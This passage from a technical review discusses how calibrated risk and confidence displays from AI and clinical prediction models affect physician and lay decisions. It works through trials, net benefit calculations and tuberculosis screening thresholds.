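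In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning display could limit such damage. They randomised 72 physicians trained in AI, who each assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

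According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists under the same title, the traffic light was based on confidence ratings from three language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the ratings were averaged. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, an average of 88% would be red and one of 99% would be orange.

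Qazi and colleagues averaged the confidence of three models to limit the miscalibration of any one of them. But if all three are ten points too confident, so is their average. The registration describes no test of the rating against correct answers, and six recommendations would be far too few for one. Even if the three flawed recommendations were the only ones with a red light, the 95% interval for the share of red recommendations that are wrong would run from 29% to 100%.

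The trial is therefore evidence for a warning display, but it does not show that calibration produced the benefit. The physicians may have become more careful only because the screen reminded them that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A third group with randomly coloured lights would have helped separate the two explanations. The two parts of the warning also conflicted. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so any benchmark accuracy above 50% overstated their reliability.

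The benefit found in this trial, where half the recommendations were flawed, might not carry over to a hospital where errors are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the warnings raised scores by 20 points on flawed recommendations but lowered them by 5 points on correct ones, because some physicians became too suspicious. The average gain over the six cases would be 7.5 points, close to what the trial found. If only one recommendation in ten were flawed, the same warnings would lower the average score by 2.5 points.

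### The same advice under different instructions

An organisation can also change how physicians use advice without changing any displayed number. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomised 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed the attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning but not its confidence, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses disagreed. The groups differed only in what they read on screen about responsibility.

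| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between physicians' confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally between physician and AI developer | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference. With shared responsibility, accuracy was 9.6 points lower than in the control group, but the interval around this difference included zero.

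Physicians in the shared responsibility and reminder groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the control group, but accuracy differed by 22 points between the first two groups. Counting only revisions would have made the two instructions look equally good.

Liu and Wu call the last column confidence calibration, but it concerns the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. They converted confidence ratings from a 1–7 scale to a 0–1 scale and took the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. An average gap of 0.040 would hardly be possible if they had calculated it for each case separately, because physicians would have to be almost certain of every correct diagnosis and have almost no confidence in every wrong one. The measure therefore probably compares averages over several cases, so overconfidence in one case can cancel underconfidence in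 another.

The result is relevant to displayed confidence because it shows how much the surrounding instructions can affect decisions. If a hospital tests a probability display with one set of instructions and then changes them, its clinicians may make different decisions from the same probabilities. However, the trial was small and open-label, and Liu and Wu warn that physicians could start ignoring the reminders after seeing them many times.

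### Lay participants follow confident advice

The most direct comparison of good and bad confidence labels comes from a study of lay participants. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone. They then saw an answer from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right on half of the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26% unaided.

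The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23) on the eight puzzles with calibrated advice, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) on the seven with miscalibrated advice. Advice on the other five puzzles had medium confidence.

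"Calibrated" usually describes a group of predictions, but Fregosi and colleagues apply it to individual answers. A system that is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers can be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but they would count the other 10% as miscalibrated. They compared cases where the confidence label matched whether the answer was correct with cases where it did not. They did not compare a group using a calibrated system with a group using a miscalibrated one.

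People who follow every high-confidence answer and ignore every low-confidence one would produce this pattern automatically, because they would gain where high confidence came with right answers and lose where it came with wrong ones. The participants leaned this way. An over-reliance index, which rises as people abandon right answers for wrong advice, was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. The corresponding under-reliance index was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice.

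The confidence label was justified on only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, little better than chance. Yet participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, at 2.48 against 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated calibrated advice 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09. So they responded much more to how confident the advice looked than to whether that confidence was justified.

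The size of the 20-point gain is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the eight with calibrated advice may have been easier to correct. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to test displayed confidence before a system is used. People act on the confidence they see, so errors in it are likely to lead to errors in their decisions.

In a 2022 study discussed by Fregosi and colleagues, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI system look more confident than it was sometimes improved people's answers. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, because showing more confidence leads them to rely on the advice more. But exaggerating confidence would do harm if the system were less accurate than its users, or if they already trusted it too much.

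### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested both calibration and a deliberate distortion. They recruited 150 lay participants in the United States for a rain forecasting task and 175 for a loan task. In the rain task, people saw the probability of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted probability that the borrower would repay it. Each participant rated 20 cases and learned the outcome after each.

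The researchers calibrated their neural networks with isotonic regression, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people who saw the calibrated figures acted much like those who saw the originals. With calibration, the correlation between the predictions and people's actions was slightly higher for rain and slightly lower for loans. An average improvement of six to eight percentage points may be too small to show in a rating from 1 to 5.

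The deliberate distortion comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Its standard formula gives the perceived weight w of a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, a value from an international survey. At this value, people treat a stated 10% as about 17% and a stated 90% as about 79%. The correction reverses the formula. For an event with a calibrated probability of 10%, the screen should show about 5%, which people will then treat as 10%. For 90%, it should show about 97%.

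In both tasks, people's actions followed the calibrated model's predictions significantly more closely with this correction than without it. Participants' stated trust did not differ significantly between the original, calibrated and corrected figures. They gave clearly lower trust ratings only to figures unrelated to the outcomes.

A higher correlation shows that people's actions tracked the displayed number more closely, but not necessarily that they made better decisions. Part of the increase may be a statistical effect, because the correction pushes the displayed probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread of numbers tends to raise a correlation. In the loan task, good decisions earned a bonus and bad ones a penalty, so comparing earnings between displays would have been more informative, but the paper gives only an overall average of $0.31.

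The correction also deliberately breaks calibration, which would be dangerous when a clinician compares the figure with a guideline. The formula would show a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 15% as about 8.5%, so a doctor applying the British threshold of 10% would not offer a statin. The paper's approximate reversal formula distorts high probabilities even more. It turns 90% into 99.8%, which would make an event that fails to happen one time in ten look almost certain.

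### Why a calibrated number can mislead a careful reader

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that using calibrated probabilities sensibly is not always enough to make the best decisions. A clinician usually combines the displayed probability with their own suspicion, which is based on things the software does not know. The researchers call the clinician rational if a higher displayed probability or a stronger suspicion never makes treatment less likely. They show that in some situations, even when the display is perfectly calibrated and the clinician's suspicion rises with the true risk, every rational way of combining the two is worse than the best possible way.

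We can add invented risks to a small example in their proof. There are 600 patients in six groups of 100, and the table shows the true frequency of the disease in each group.

| Clinician's own suspicion | Screen shows 30% | Screen shows 40% | Screen shows 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | no patients |
| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The display is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients it gives a 30% chance of disease, 90 have the disease, as do 80 of the 200 at 40% and 70 of the 100 at 70%. The clinician's suspicion is also informative, since 10% of patients under low suspicion have the disease, compared with 40% under medium and 50% under high.

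The middle column is the problem because, among patients with a displayed 40%, those who worry the clinician more have the lower risk. This could happen if a blood result that only the software uses points to a mild virus in patients with a cough but to a serious disease in patients without one. The cough raises the clinician's suspicion whatever the blood result is.

The comparison of options below assumes that the clinician treats patients whose risk is 25% or more, which means the harm of one needless treatment counts one third as much as the benefit of one correct treatment.

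| Basis for treatment | Patients treated | With the disease | Without it | Correct treatments minus one third of needless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display alone | 600 | 240 | 360 | 120 |
| Suspicion alone | 500 | 230 | 270 | 140 |
| Best rational combination | 400 | 220 | 180 | 160 |
| True risk in each group | 300 | 210 | 90 | 180 |

The calibrated number is still useful here because combining it with the clinician's suspicion works better than using either alone. But to reach 180, the clinician would have to treat the less worrying patients among those at 40% and leave the more worrying ones untreated. A sensible clinician wouldn't do this without records showing that it works.

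A display is aligned with its user if this kind of reversal never occurs. In symbols, with h for the user's own confidence and b for the displayed probability:

P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation. In the example it is 60 percentage points, the difference between 70% and 10% in the middle column. If there are no violations, some rational way of combining the display with the operator's own judgement is optimal. A display has human-aligned calibration if it is both aligned and calibrated.

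One way to achieve it is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the display separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the clinician would first enter how suspicious they are. The software would then show 10% or 70% instead of 30% or 40%, and the clinician could treat every patient shown at 70%.

This solution has practical drawbacks. Clinicians would have to record a judgement before seeing the number, and two clinicians with different suspicions could see different probabilities for the same patient. Each level of suspicion would also need enough patients to be calibrated separately. An ordinary calibration test does not record what clinicians thought beforehand, so it cannot detect misalignment. A hospital that runs a model silently could collect these judgements at the same time.

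### Testing alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the problem in existing data, which held 15,063 answers from 471 lay participants. The participants had judged which period a painting came from, whether an online comment was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In all four tasks, people's confidence separated right from wrong answers better after they saw the AI system's confidence. But they outperformed the system alone only in the city task, which also had the smallest alignment errors.

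In the income task, the AUROC was 77.3% for people alone, 79.9% for people with AI and 80.0% for the AI system alone. The four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, so comparing them gives weak evidence that alignment caused the difference. The researchers asked for a study that varied alignment within a single task.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a study in which 703 lay participants each played 24 rounds of a card game. In every round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI system's probability of red and could change their guess. Each point won was worth £0.12.

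Three groups of about 100 people saw the same AI probabilities, which were perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards each group saw. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI probability. The third saw a sample biased the opposite way, so participants tended to underestimate red where the AI system did too. The maximum alignment error was 0.06 for the first group, 0.10 for the second and 0.20 for the third.

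When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than those in the poorly aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. The AI system also led some of these participants away from good first guesses, so the advantage did not extend to every round. In the poorly aligned group, the system and the participants disagreed less often, so it had fewer chances to correct them.

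Ranking the groups by expected calibration error would have reversed their order by decision quality. Measured on the rounds people played, the error was 0.036 in the poorly aligned group, 0.055 with fair samples and 0.090 with exaggerated ones. The AI system was the same in each group, so the differences come from the particular rounds. They still show that people can make the worst decisions with the display that has the lowest measured calibration error.

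The 15-point difference overstates what better software could achieve, because the researchers produced it by changing the participants' own information, which a hospital cannot do with its clinicians. A fourth group of 100 participants gives a more realistic estimate. They saw the same biased cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities by multicalibration, using data from 302 other people. The maximum alignment error fell to 0.12, and participants made the best final guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for an improvement was strong when their first guess was already the best one and weak when it was not.

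The theory explains only part of the results. It sets an upper limit on how well rational players can do. The researchers calculated that this limit hardly differed between groups, but actual decisions differed much more. Alignment therefore seems to have helped players in this game more by making good strategies easier to find than by making better ones possible.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study this learning problem in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. Suppose a clinician has four levels of suspicion and the screen can show 100 different probabilities. Without alignment, the clinician may have to learn the right decision separately for all 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the clinician needs to learn only one decision threshold for each level of suspicion, four in total. The researchers prove that the total loss from mistakes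 made while learning then no longer grows with the number of values the screen can show. In data from two earlier experiments, assuming perfect alignment still helped when the display was only approximately aligned.

The proof assumes that the decision maker eventually learns the correct answer in every case. The researchers give the example of a doctor who starts antibiotics before a culture comes back and later sees the result. In much of medicine, patients with low displayed risks often never have the definitive test, so clinicians may not learn how to use the display even after years of experience with it.

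### From lay participants to clinicians

The experiments with lay participants are most informative about simple reactions to a display. People give more weight to confident advice, even when the confidence is almost uninformative, and the trials with flawed recommendations show that bad advice can mislead physicians too. Clinicians probably also favor confident advice, although experience with a particular disease may weaken this tendency.

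The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to clinicians. In the logic puzzles, the simulated system was about twice as accurate as people working alone, so they had a lot to gain from good advice. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial were already right 73% of the time, and a standard model raised their accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. To help users who are nearly as accurate as the software, a confidence display has to identify the few cases in which the software is right and they are wrong.

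Alignment may be a bigger problem in medicine than in a card game, because what clinicians notice about a patient often overlaps with the software's inputs. The radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence are consistent with this, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test a display that accounted for the radiologists' own judgement. The 2-point gain from multicalibration in a game with known odds is weak evidence for building such a display into hospital software.

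Calibration has a clearer benefit when clinicians follow an explicit threshold, because overestimated risks then lead directly to needless treatment, as those from NICE Framingham would have. It is still unclear how much calibration helps when clinicians combine the estimated risk with everything else they know and decide without a fixed rule.

A trial could answer this using past cases with known outcomes, so that distorted probabilities would not endanger any patient. It would have to be larger than most existing trials. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 73% to 78%, researchers would need about 1,160 decisions per group, or 116 clinicians with ten cases each. They would need more if some clinicians are consistently better than others. Liu and Wu had 24 physicians per group, enough to detect a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points but not 5.

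## Does the test still hold when the operator moves the threshold?

One hospital may investigate every patient whose stated risk is 10% or more, while another waits until 30%, and either may move its threshold when staff or money run short. Testers rarely know which thresholds operators will choose, but they don't need to if the displayed figures are well-calibrated probabilities. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, report a proof that a model with moderate calibration does no harm at any threshold, meaning that acting on its figures is, on average, at least as good as either treating everyone or treating no one. The proof assumes that the threshold reflects the operator's own view of how bad each kind of error is.

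### Net benefit

"Good" here refers to net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts needless ones at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of treated patients who have the event, FP the number of treated patients who do not, and t the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine needless treatments offset one correct one. Treating no one gives a net benefit of 0. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to 50 correct treatments and no needless ones per 1,000 patients. "Treatment" can mean any intervention, including surgery or a further test.

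The result follows from a little algebra. Consider all patients with a stated risk of p. If the model is calibrated, a share p of them have the event, so treating them contributes, per patient,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Whatever the threshold t, treating a patient makes a positive contribution if p is above t and a negative one if p is below it. An operator who treats patients at or above the threshold therefore gains every positive contribution and avoids every negative one. Treating no one would give up the positive contributions, and treating everyone would add the negative ones, so neither can do better.

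### The same error at different thresholds

The argument fails if the event does not occur at the stated frequency. In the invented cohort of 1,000 patients, the correct risks are 5%, 15% and 40%, but the faulty display doubles them to 10%, 30% and 80%. At a threshold of 10%, a hospital with the correct figures treats 500 patients, of whom 125 have the event. Its net benefit is 0.125 − 0.375 × 1/9 = 0.083. With the doubled figures, every patient reaches 10%, so the hospital treats all 1,000 and its net benefit falls to 0.056.

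Researchers usually plot net benefit against the threshold, which gives a decision curve. The table shows some points on the curves for this cohort.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Correct risks | Doubled risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 12% | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 20% | −0.063 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 30% | −0.214 | 0.029 | −0.036 |
| 50% | −0.700 | 0 | −0.040 |

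At a threshold of 10%, the doubled figures neither help nor harm, because the hospital does exactly as well as it would by treating everyone without a model. At 12%, the error does not worsen the results. At 30%, the doubled figures are harmful, because the hospital gives 125 correct and 375 needless treatments and would do better to treat no one.

Doubling the figures changes the decision only for patients whose correct risk is between half the threshold and the threshold. At a threshold of 12%, that range is 6% to 12%, and no patients in this cohort fall within it. At 30%, the range is 15% to 30%, which includes the 300 patients with a correct risk of 15%. The expected calibration error is 0.15 whatever the threshold, so an operator cannot use it to determine which thresholds are safe.

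An operator with one fixed threshold needs less than full calibration. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, consider scores where a higher value always means a higher risk. Such a score has the highest net benefit that any order-preserving correction could achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the operator's threshold. Patients far from the threshold get the right decision even if their risk estimates are quite inaccurate. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also describes net benefit as most sensitive to miscalibration close to the treatment threshold.

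Mishra and colleagues used this result to design a recalibration method for the American pooled cohort equations. A 2013 guideline recommended statins above a ten-year risk of 7.5%, which implies that the benefit of a correct treatment is about 12 times the harm of an unnecessary one. When estimating the new intercept and slope, their method gives more weight to patients whose observed risk is near 7.5%. In a subgroup of an ethnically diverse American cohort, it produced a higher estimated net benefit than ordinary logistic recalibration.

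The method loses precision because it in effect uses fewer patients. It also ties the correction to one threshold. If a later guideline moved the threshold to 15%, the method would have focused on risk estimates that no longer determined who got a statin. Mishra and colleagues offer a version for a range of thresholds, such as 5% to 10%, which suits an operator who expects to move the threshold within known limits.

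### ADNEX at thresholds from 5% to 40%

Van Calster and colleagues found that the ovarian tumour model ADNEX was miscalibrated, with an O:E ratio of 1.23, but still had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to all 894 women or to none. This held at all the thresholds clinicians had proposed.

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX selected 578 women for advanced surgery, 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to about 14 more correct operations per 1,000 women, with no additional unnecessary ones.

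The researchers then recalibrated the intercept and slope on the same women. Their reported sensitivity and specificity imply that this moved about 118 women above the 10% threshold, about 13 with a malignant tumour and 105 with a benign one. That threshold treats one correct operation as worth nine needless ones, so the 13 barely outweigh the 105, and net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. The substantial underestimate of risk therefore hardly mattered at this threshold. Recalibration would move different women across another threshold and could matter more there.

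Measures that ignore the relative harm of false positives and false negatives supported the opposite conclusion. After recalibration, the share of women classified correctly at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, and the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A hospital relying on either measure would have rejected the better-calibrated figures.

The Youden index is also a common way to choose a threshold, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against it. Maximising the index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence of the disease. For ADNEX that would be 49%, higher than any threshold the clinicians proposed.

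An operator can instead decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false positive, then search the data for the cut-off that works best. Counting a missed cancer as nine times worse implies a threshold of 10%, but the best cut-off was 6% on the original ADNEX risks and 15% on the recalibrated ones. These two cut-offs select the same women, because recalibration keeps them in the same order of risk. The 6% is below 10% partly because ADNEX understated the risks. The gap between 10% and 15% after recalibration may be mostly chance, since using the higher cut-off would raise net benefit only from 0.444 to about 0.446.

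### Gaps in the guarantee

Doing no worse than treating everyone or no one is a low standard. Even a display that showed the cohort's overall rate of 15% for every patient would meet it at every threshold.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. Suppose again that a corrected model shows 40% for 100 men and 100 women, and that 60 of the men and 20 of the women have the event. At a threshold of 30%, the hospital treats all of them. This is better than treating no one overall, but worse for the women. At that threshold, their 80 needless treatments outweigh their 20 correct ones, because it would take about 34 correct treatments to balance them.

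If patients set their own thresholds, even the average outcome can suffer. Suppose the women in this example accept treatment at a risk of 30% or more and the men only at 50% or more. Even though the displayed 40% is calibrated, it leads to treatment for all the women, whose true risk of 20% is below their threshold, and none of the men, whose true risk of 60% is above theirs. Treating no one would have been better. Thresholds can safely differ between patients only if, among patients with the same displayed figure, those with low thresholds have the same average risk as those with high ones. A calibration test that ignores patients' preferences cannot check this, but separate calibration curves for men and women would reveal the problem here.

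### Tests for unknown users

Moderate calibration is hard to test when a display gives probabilities for ten diagnoses, because few patients get the same ten figures. Machine-learning researchers have therefore defined weaker requirements that still protect users when the developer does not know how serious each kind of error is for them.

Decision calibration compares the results users should expect from following the display with the results they get. For a yes-or-no treatment decision, the expected number of events must match the observed number both among patients above the threshold and among those below it. The faulty display in the cohort fails this test at a 30% threshold. It predicts 250 events among the 500 treated patients and a net benefit of 0.143, but the hospital observes 125 events and a net benefit of −0.036. Testing two groups takes far fewer patients than estimating a whole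 calibration curve. Even with many diagnoses, the groups are defined by the few actions users can take.

A pass applies only to the thresholds the testers included. Suppose the display shows risks of 5%, 20% and 32.5% when the correct risks are 5%, 15% and 40%. The display passes at a threshold of 10% because it predicts 125 events among the 500 treated patients and 125 occur. If the operator moves the threshold to 18%, the hospital still treats the 300 patients whose displayed risk is 20%, although their correct risk is only 15%. The net benefit is then 0.043, compared with 0.054 if the display showed the correct risks. When there are only two outcomes, decision calibration at every possible threshold is the same as moderate calibration.

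U-calibration is a weaker requirement that covers every user. For each possible set of costs, it measures how much worse a user did by following the display than by always taking the single best action, such as treating everyone or no one. The U-calibration error is the largest such shortfall, with all users' gains and losses on a common scale. Moderate calibration guarantees that this error is zero, so measuring it tests the guarantee directly. The display with 5%, 20% and 32.5% passes at every threshold even though two of its three figures are wrong, while the display with doubled figures fails.

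So a developer who cannot achieve full calibration may still be able to promise that no user will be worse off for following the display. As before, the promise holds only on average and only for users who act on the displayed probability alone, so it does not cover clinicians who combine it with their own suspicion. It also requires the system to display probabilities.

### Tuberculosis scores

Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis displays an abnormality score. The operator, usually a national or local screening programme, decides what score should lead to a laboratory test of the patient's sputum (coughed-up mucus). A threshold of 40 has no meaning outside the software that produced the score, and the same is true of match scores in police face recognition.

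Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, compared three versions of one such program on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them. The AUROCs were nearly the same, but the median score was 28 with version 5, 35 with version 6 and 11 with version 7.

| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
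| Cases missed at a threshold of 40 | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| People tested at a threshold of 40 | 27% | 46% | 10% |
| Threshold closest to the radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |
| People tested at that threshold | 27% | 24% | 34% |

A programme that updated from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold of 40 would have missed 33 of the 99 cases instead of 11. Its staff might have welcomed the change at first, because the laboratory would have had less than a quarter as much work as before.

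At their respective thresholds of 40, 47 and 20, the versions each found about as many cases as an experienced radiologist, who caught 81%. The thresholds are therefore comparable with each other, but they are not necessarily best for any programme, because Fehr and colleagues did not weigh missed cases against tests. By a rough calculation from their figures, lowering the threshold of version 6 from 47 to 40 would have found about 6 more of the known cases but required about 2,200 more tests, or some 370 per additional case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the budget and on how much harm an undetected case does.

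Missing outcomes make these results less certain. Only people with symptoms or a version 5 score above 25 had to give sputum, so the study could not count cases among the others, including any that a newer version might have flagged.

Similar shifts appeared in other comparisons. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports that in South Africa and Lesotho, versions 6 and 7 needed very different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity, although its data were not typical of screening. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that an update to Lunit's software raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so the share of healthy people sent for needless tests rose from about 54% to 77%. A new threshold restored the intended sensitivity of 90%, but the new version was then not significantly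 more specific than the old one. The paper recommends treating an update as a change to a clinical intervention, with a silent trial beforehand and a plan for reverting to the old version.

### The WHO toolkit

In April 2021, WHO published *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a method for choosing the threshold locally. It has six main steps and is for programmes that have already decided to use the software.

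1. The programme defines where it will use the software. Screening in the community and sorting patients in a clinic need separate studies, because typically fewer than 5% of people have tuberculosis in the first setting and 10% to 20% in the second.
2. It chooses a study design. It can enrol everyone eligible in turn, or it can select known cases and people known to be free of the disease. The second design is smaller and faster, but the participants may not resemble the people the programme will screen.
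3. Every participant has a chest X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the score. WHO prefers a rapid molecular test such as Xpert.
4. The programme recruits enough cases to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points.
5. It uploads the scores and test results to an online tool and enters the size of the population, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the price of a test.
6. For each possible threshold, the tool calculates sensitivity, specificity, the numbers of cases found and missed, and the cost of testing. The programme then chooses.

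The third step avoids the problem of missing outcomes. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a paper on an earlier South African study, also recommends testing every pilot participant's sputum, rather than only that of participants who score above a provisional threshold.

The fourth step is expensive. WHO's numbers match the standard formula, in which s is the expected sensitivity:

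cases needed = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / 0.05²

For a sensitivity of 70%, this gives 323 cases. If 2% of the population have tuberculosis, the programme has to enrol 16,150 people to find that many. At the $13 per test that WHO assumes, the tests alone would cost about $210,000. In a clinic where 20% have the disease, 1,615 people are enough. Software of this type is less specific in people with HIV and may be less accurate in people who have had tuberculosis before. A programme that wants a separate threshold for either group needs another 323 cases from that group.

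The final choice of threshold remains a judgement. In WHO's fictional example of a prison service, a threshold of 10 misses only 14 cases, but testing costs $1.83 million. At a threshold of 99, testing costs about $63,000 but misses 93% of cases. The tool displays the Youden index, which WHO says users should weigh against their own priorities. At a prevalence of 2%, choosing the threshold by that index would mean accepting 49 needless tests per case, whether or not the programme can pay for them.

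An average cost per case can be misleading. In the prison example it is $614 at the lowest threshold, but that average combines people with high scores, who often have tuberculosis, with people who score just above 10, who rarely do. To decide whether to raise the threshold slightly, the programme needs to know how many cases it would find among people who score just above the current threshold.

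### Cheaper ways to choose a threshold

Many programmes cannot afford a study of this size. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology* describes three alternatives that each start with a rough threshold, for example from the manufacturer or published research.

Iterative calibration improves the threshold while screening continues. The programme sets a target, such as a certain sensitivity or reduction in tests, and calls back a sample of screened people for laboratory tests. It then adjusts the threshold, draws another sample and pools the results, repeating these steps until it meets the target. If the target involves sensitivity, the samples must include people who scored below the threshold, because the programme would otherwise never find the cases it missed.

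Reactive adjustment uses no planned sample. The programme lowers the threshold if many people below it turn out to have tuberculosis, and raises it if too few tests are positive. It learns of missed cases only if people with low scores get tested for another reason, such as a persistent cough, so it may not notice cases without symptoms.

The last alternative is to keep the first threshold for the whole programme, which the guide calls "set and forget" and does not generally recommend. It works only if the people screened resemble the group that somebody else used to choose the threshold. Even in a single population, different products need different thresholds. In a study in Bangladesh that the guide cites, CAD4TB reached a sensitivity of 85% at a threshold of 0.70, and InferRead DR Chest reached it at 0.45. At those thresholds, CAD4TB avoided 70% of laboratory tests and InferRead avoided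 61%.

### Moving the threshold in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) follows a screening programme that moved its threshold twice in its first year. Médecins Sans Frontières ran the programme with Manila's health department in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of the city, using version 7 of CAD4TB.

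Radiologists had previously sent 35% of people for an Xpert test. The team ran the software on 641 of the earlier X-rays and ranked them by score. The top 35% had scores of about 27 or more, and the team chose a slightly lower threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases at the start. The laboratory could test 30 people a day and the mobile site screened up to 87, so 35% was also the most the laboratory could handle.

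After two weeks, the software was referring 37.5% of people, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, the team looked at test results by score. It found tuberculosis in 1.5% of people with scores from 28 to 31 and in 3.5% of those with scores from 32 to 35, and it raised the threshold to 32. On the data collected so far, this would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of 340 known cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, about a quarter.

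The team had thus measured by hand how often the event occurs near the threshold, as Mishra and colleagues require for a score with a fixed threshold. It stopped testing people with a 1.5% chance of tuberculosis but continued to test those with a 3.5% chance, which implies a decision threshold, in the usual sense, between those two probabilities. It was therefore willing to accept somewhere between 28 and 66 negative tests for each case found.

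That exchange rate depended partly on conditions in the laboratory. Staff told the researchers that the best threshold depended on how many test machines were working and how many people came to be screened. An operator who raises the threshold because a machine has broken down may still consider a missed case just as harmful. Such a threshold no longer reflects only the harm of the two errors, so the guarantee for calibrated probabilities does not apply to it directly. But if the programme knew how common tuberculosis was among people just below the threshold, it could still work out how many cases a second machine would find.

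The Manila figures have the same weakness as reactive adjustment. People below the threshold had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms, so the 340 cases do not include anyone with a low score and no symptoms. The threshold of 32 may therefore miss more cases than the data show. The researchers also lacked reliable information on HIV and could not check whether some groups needed their own threshold.

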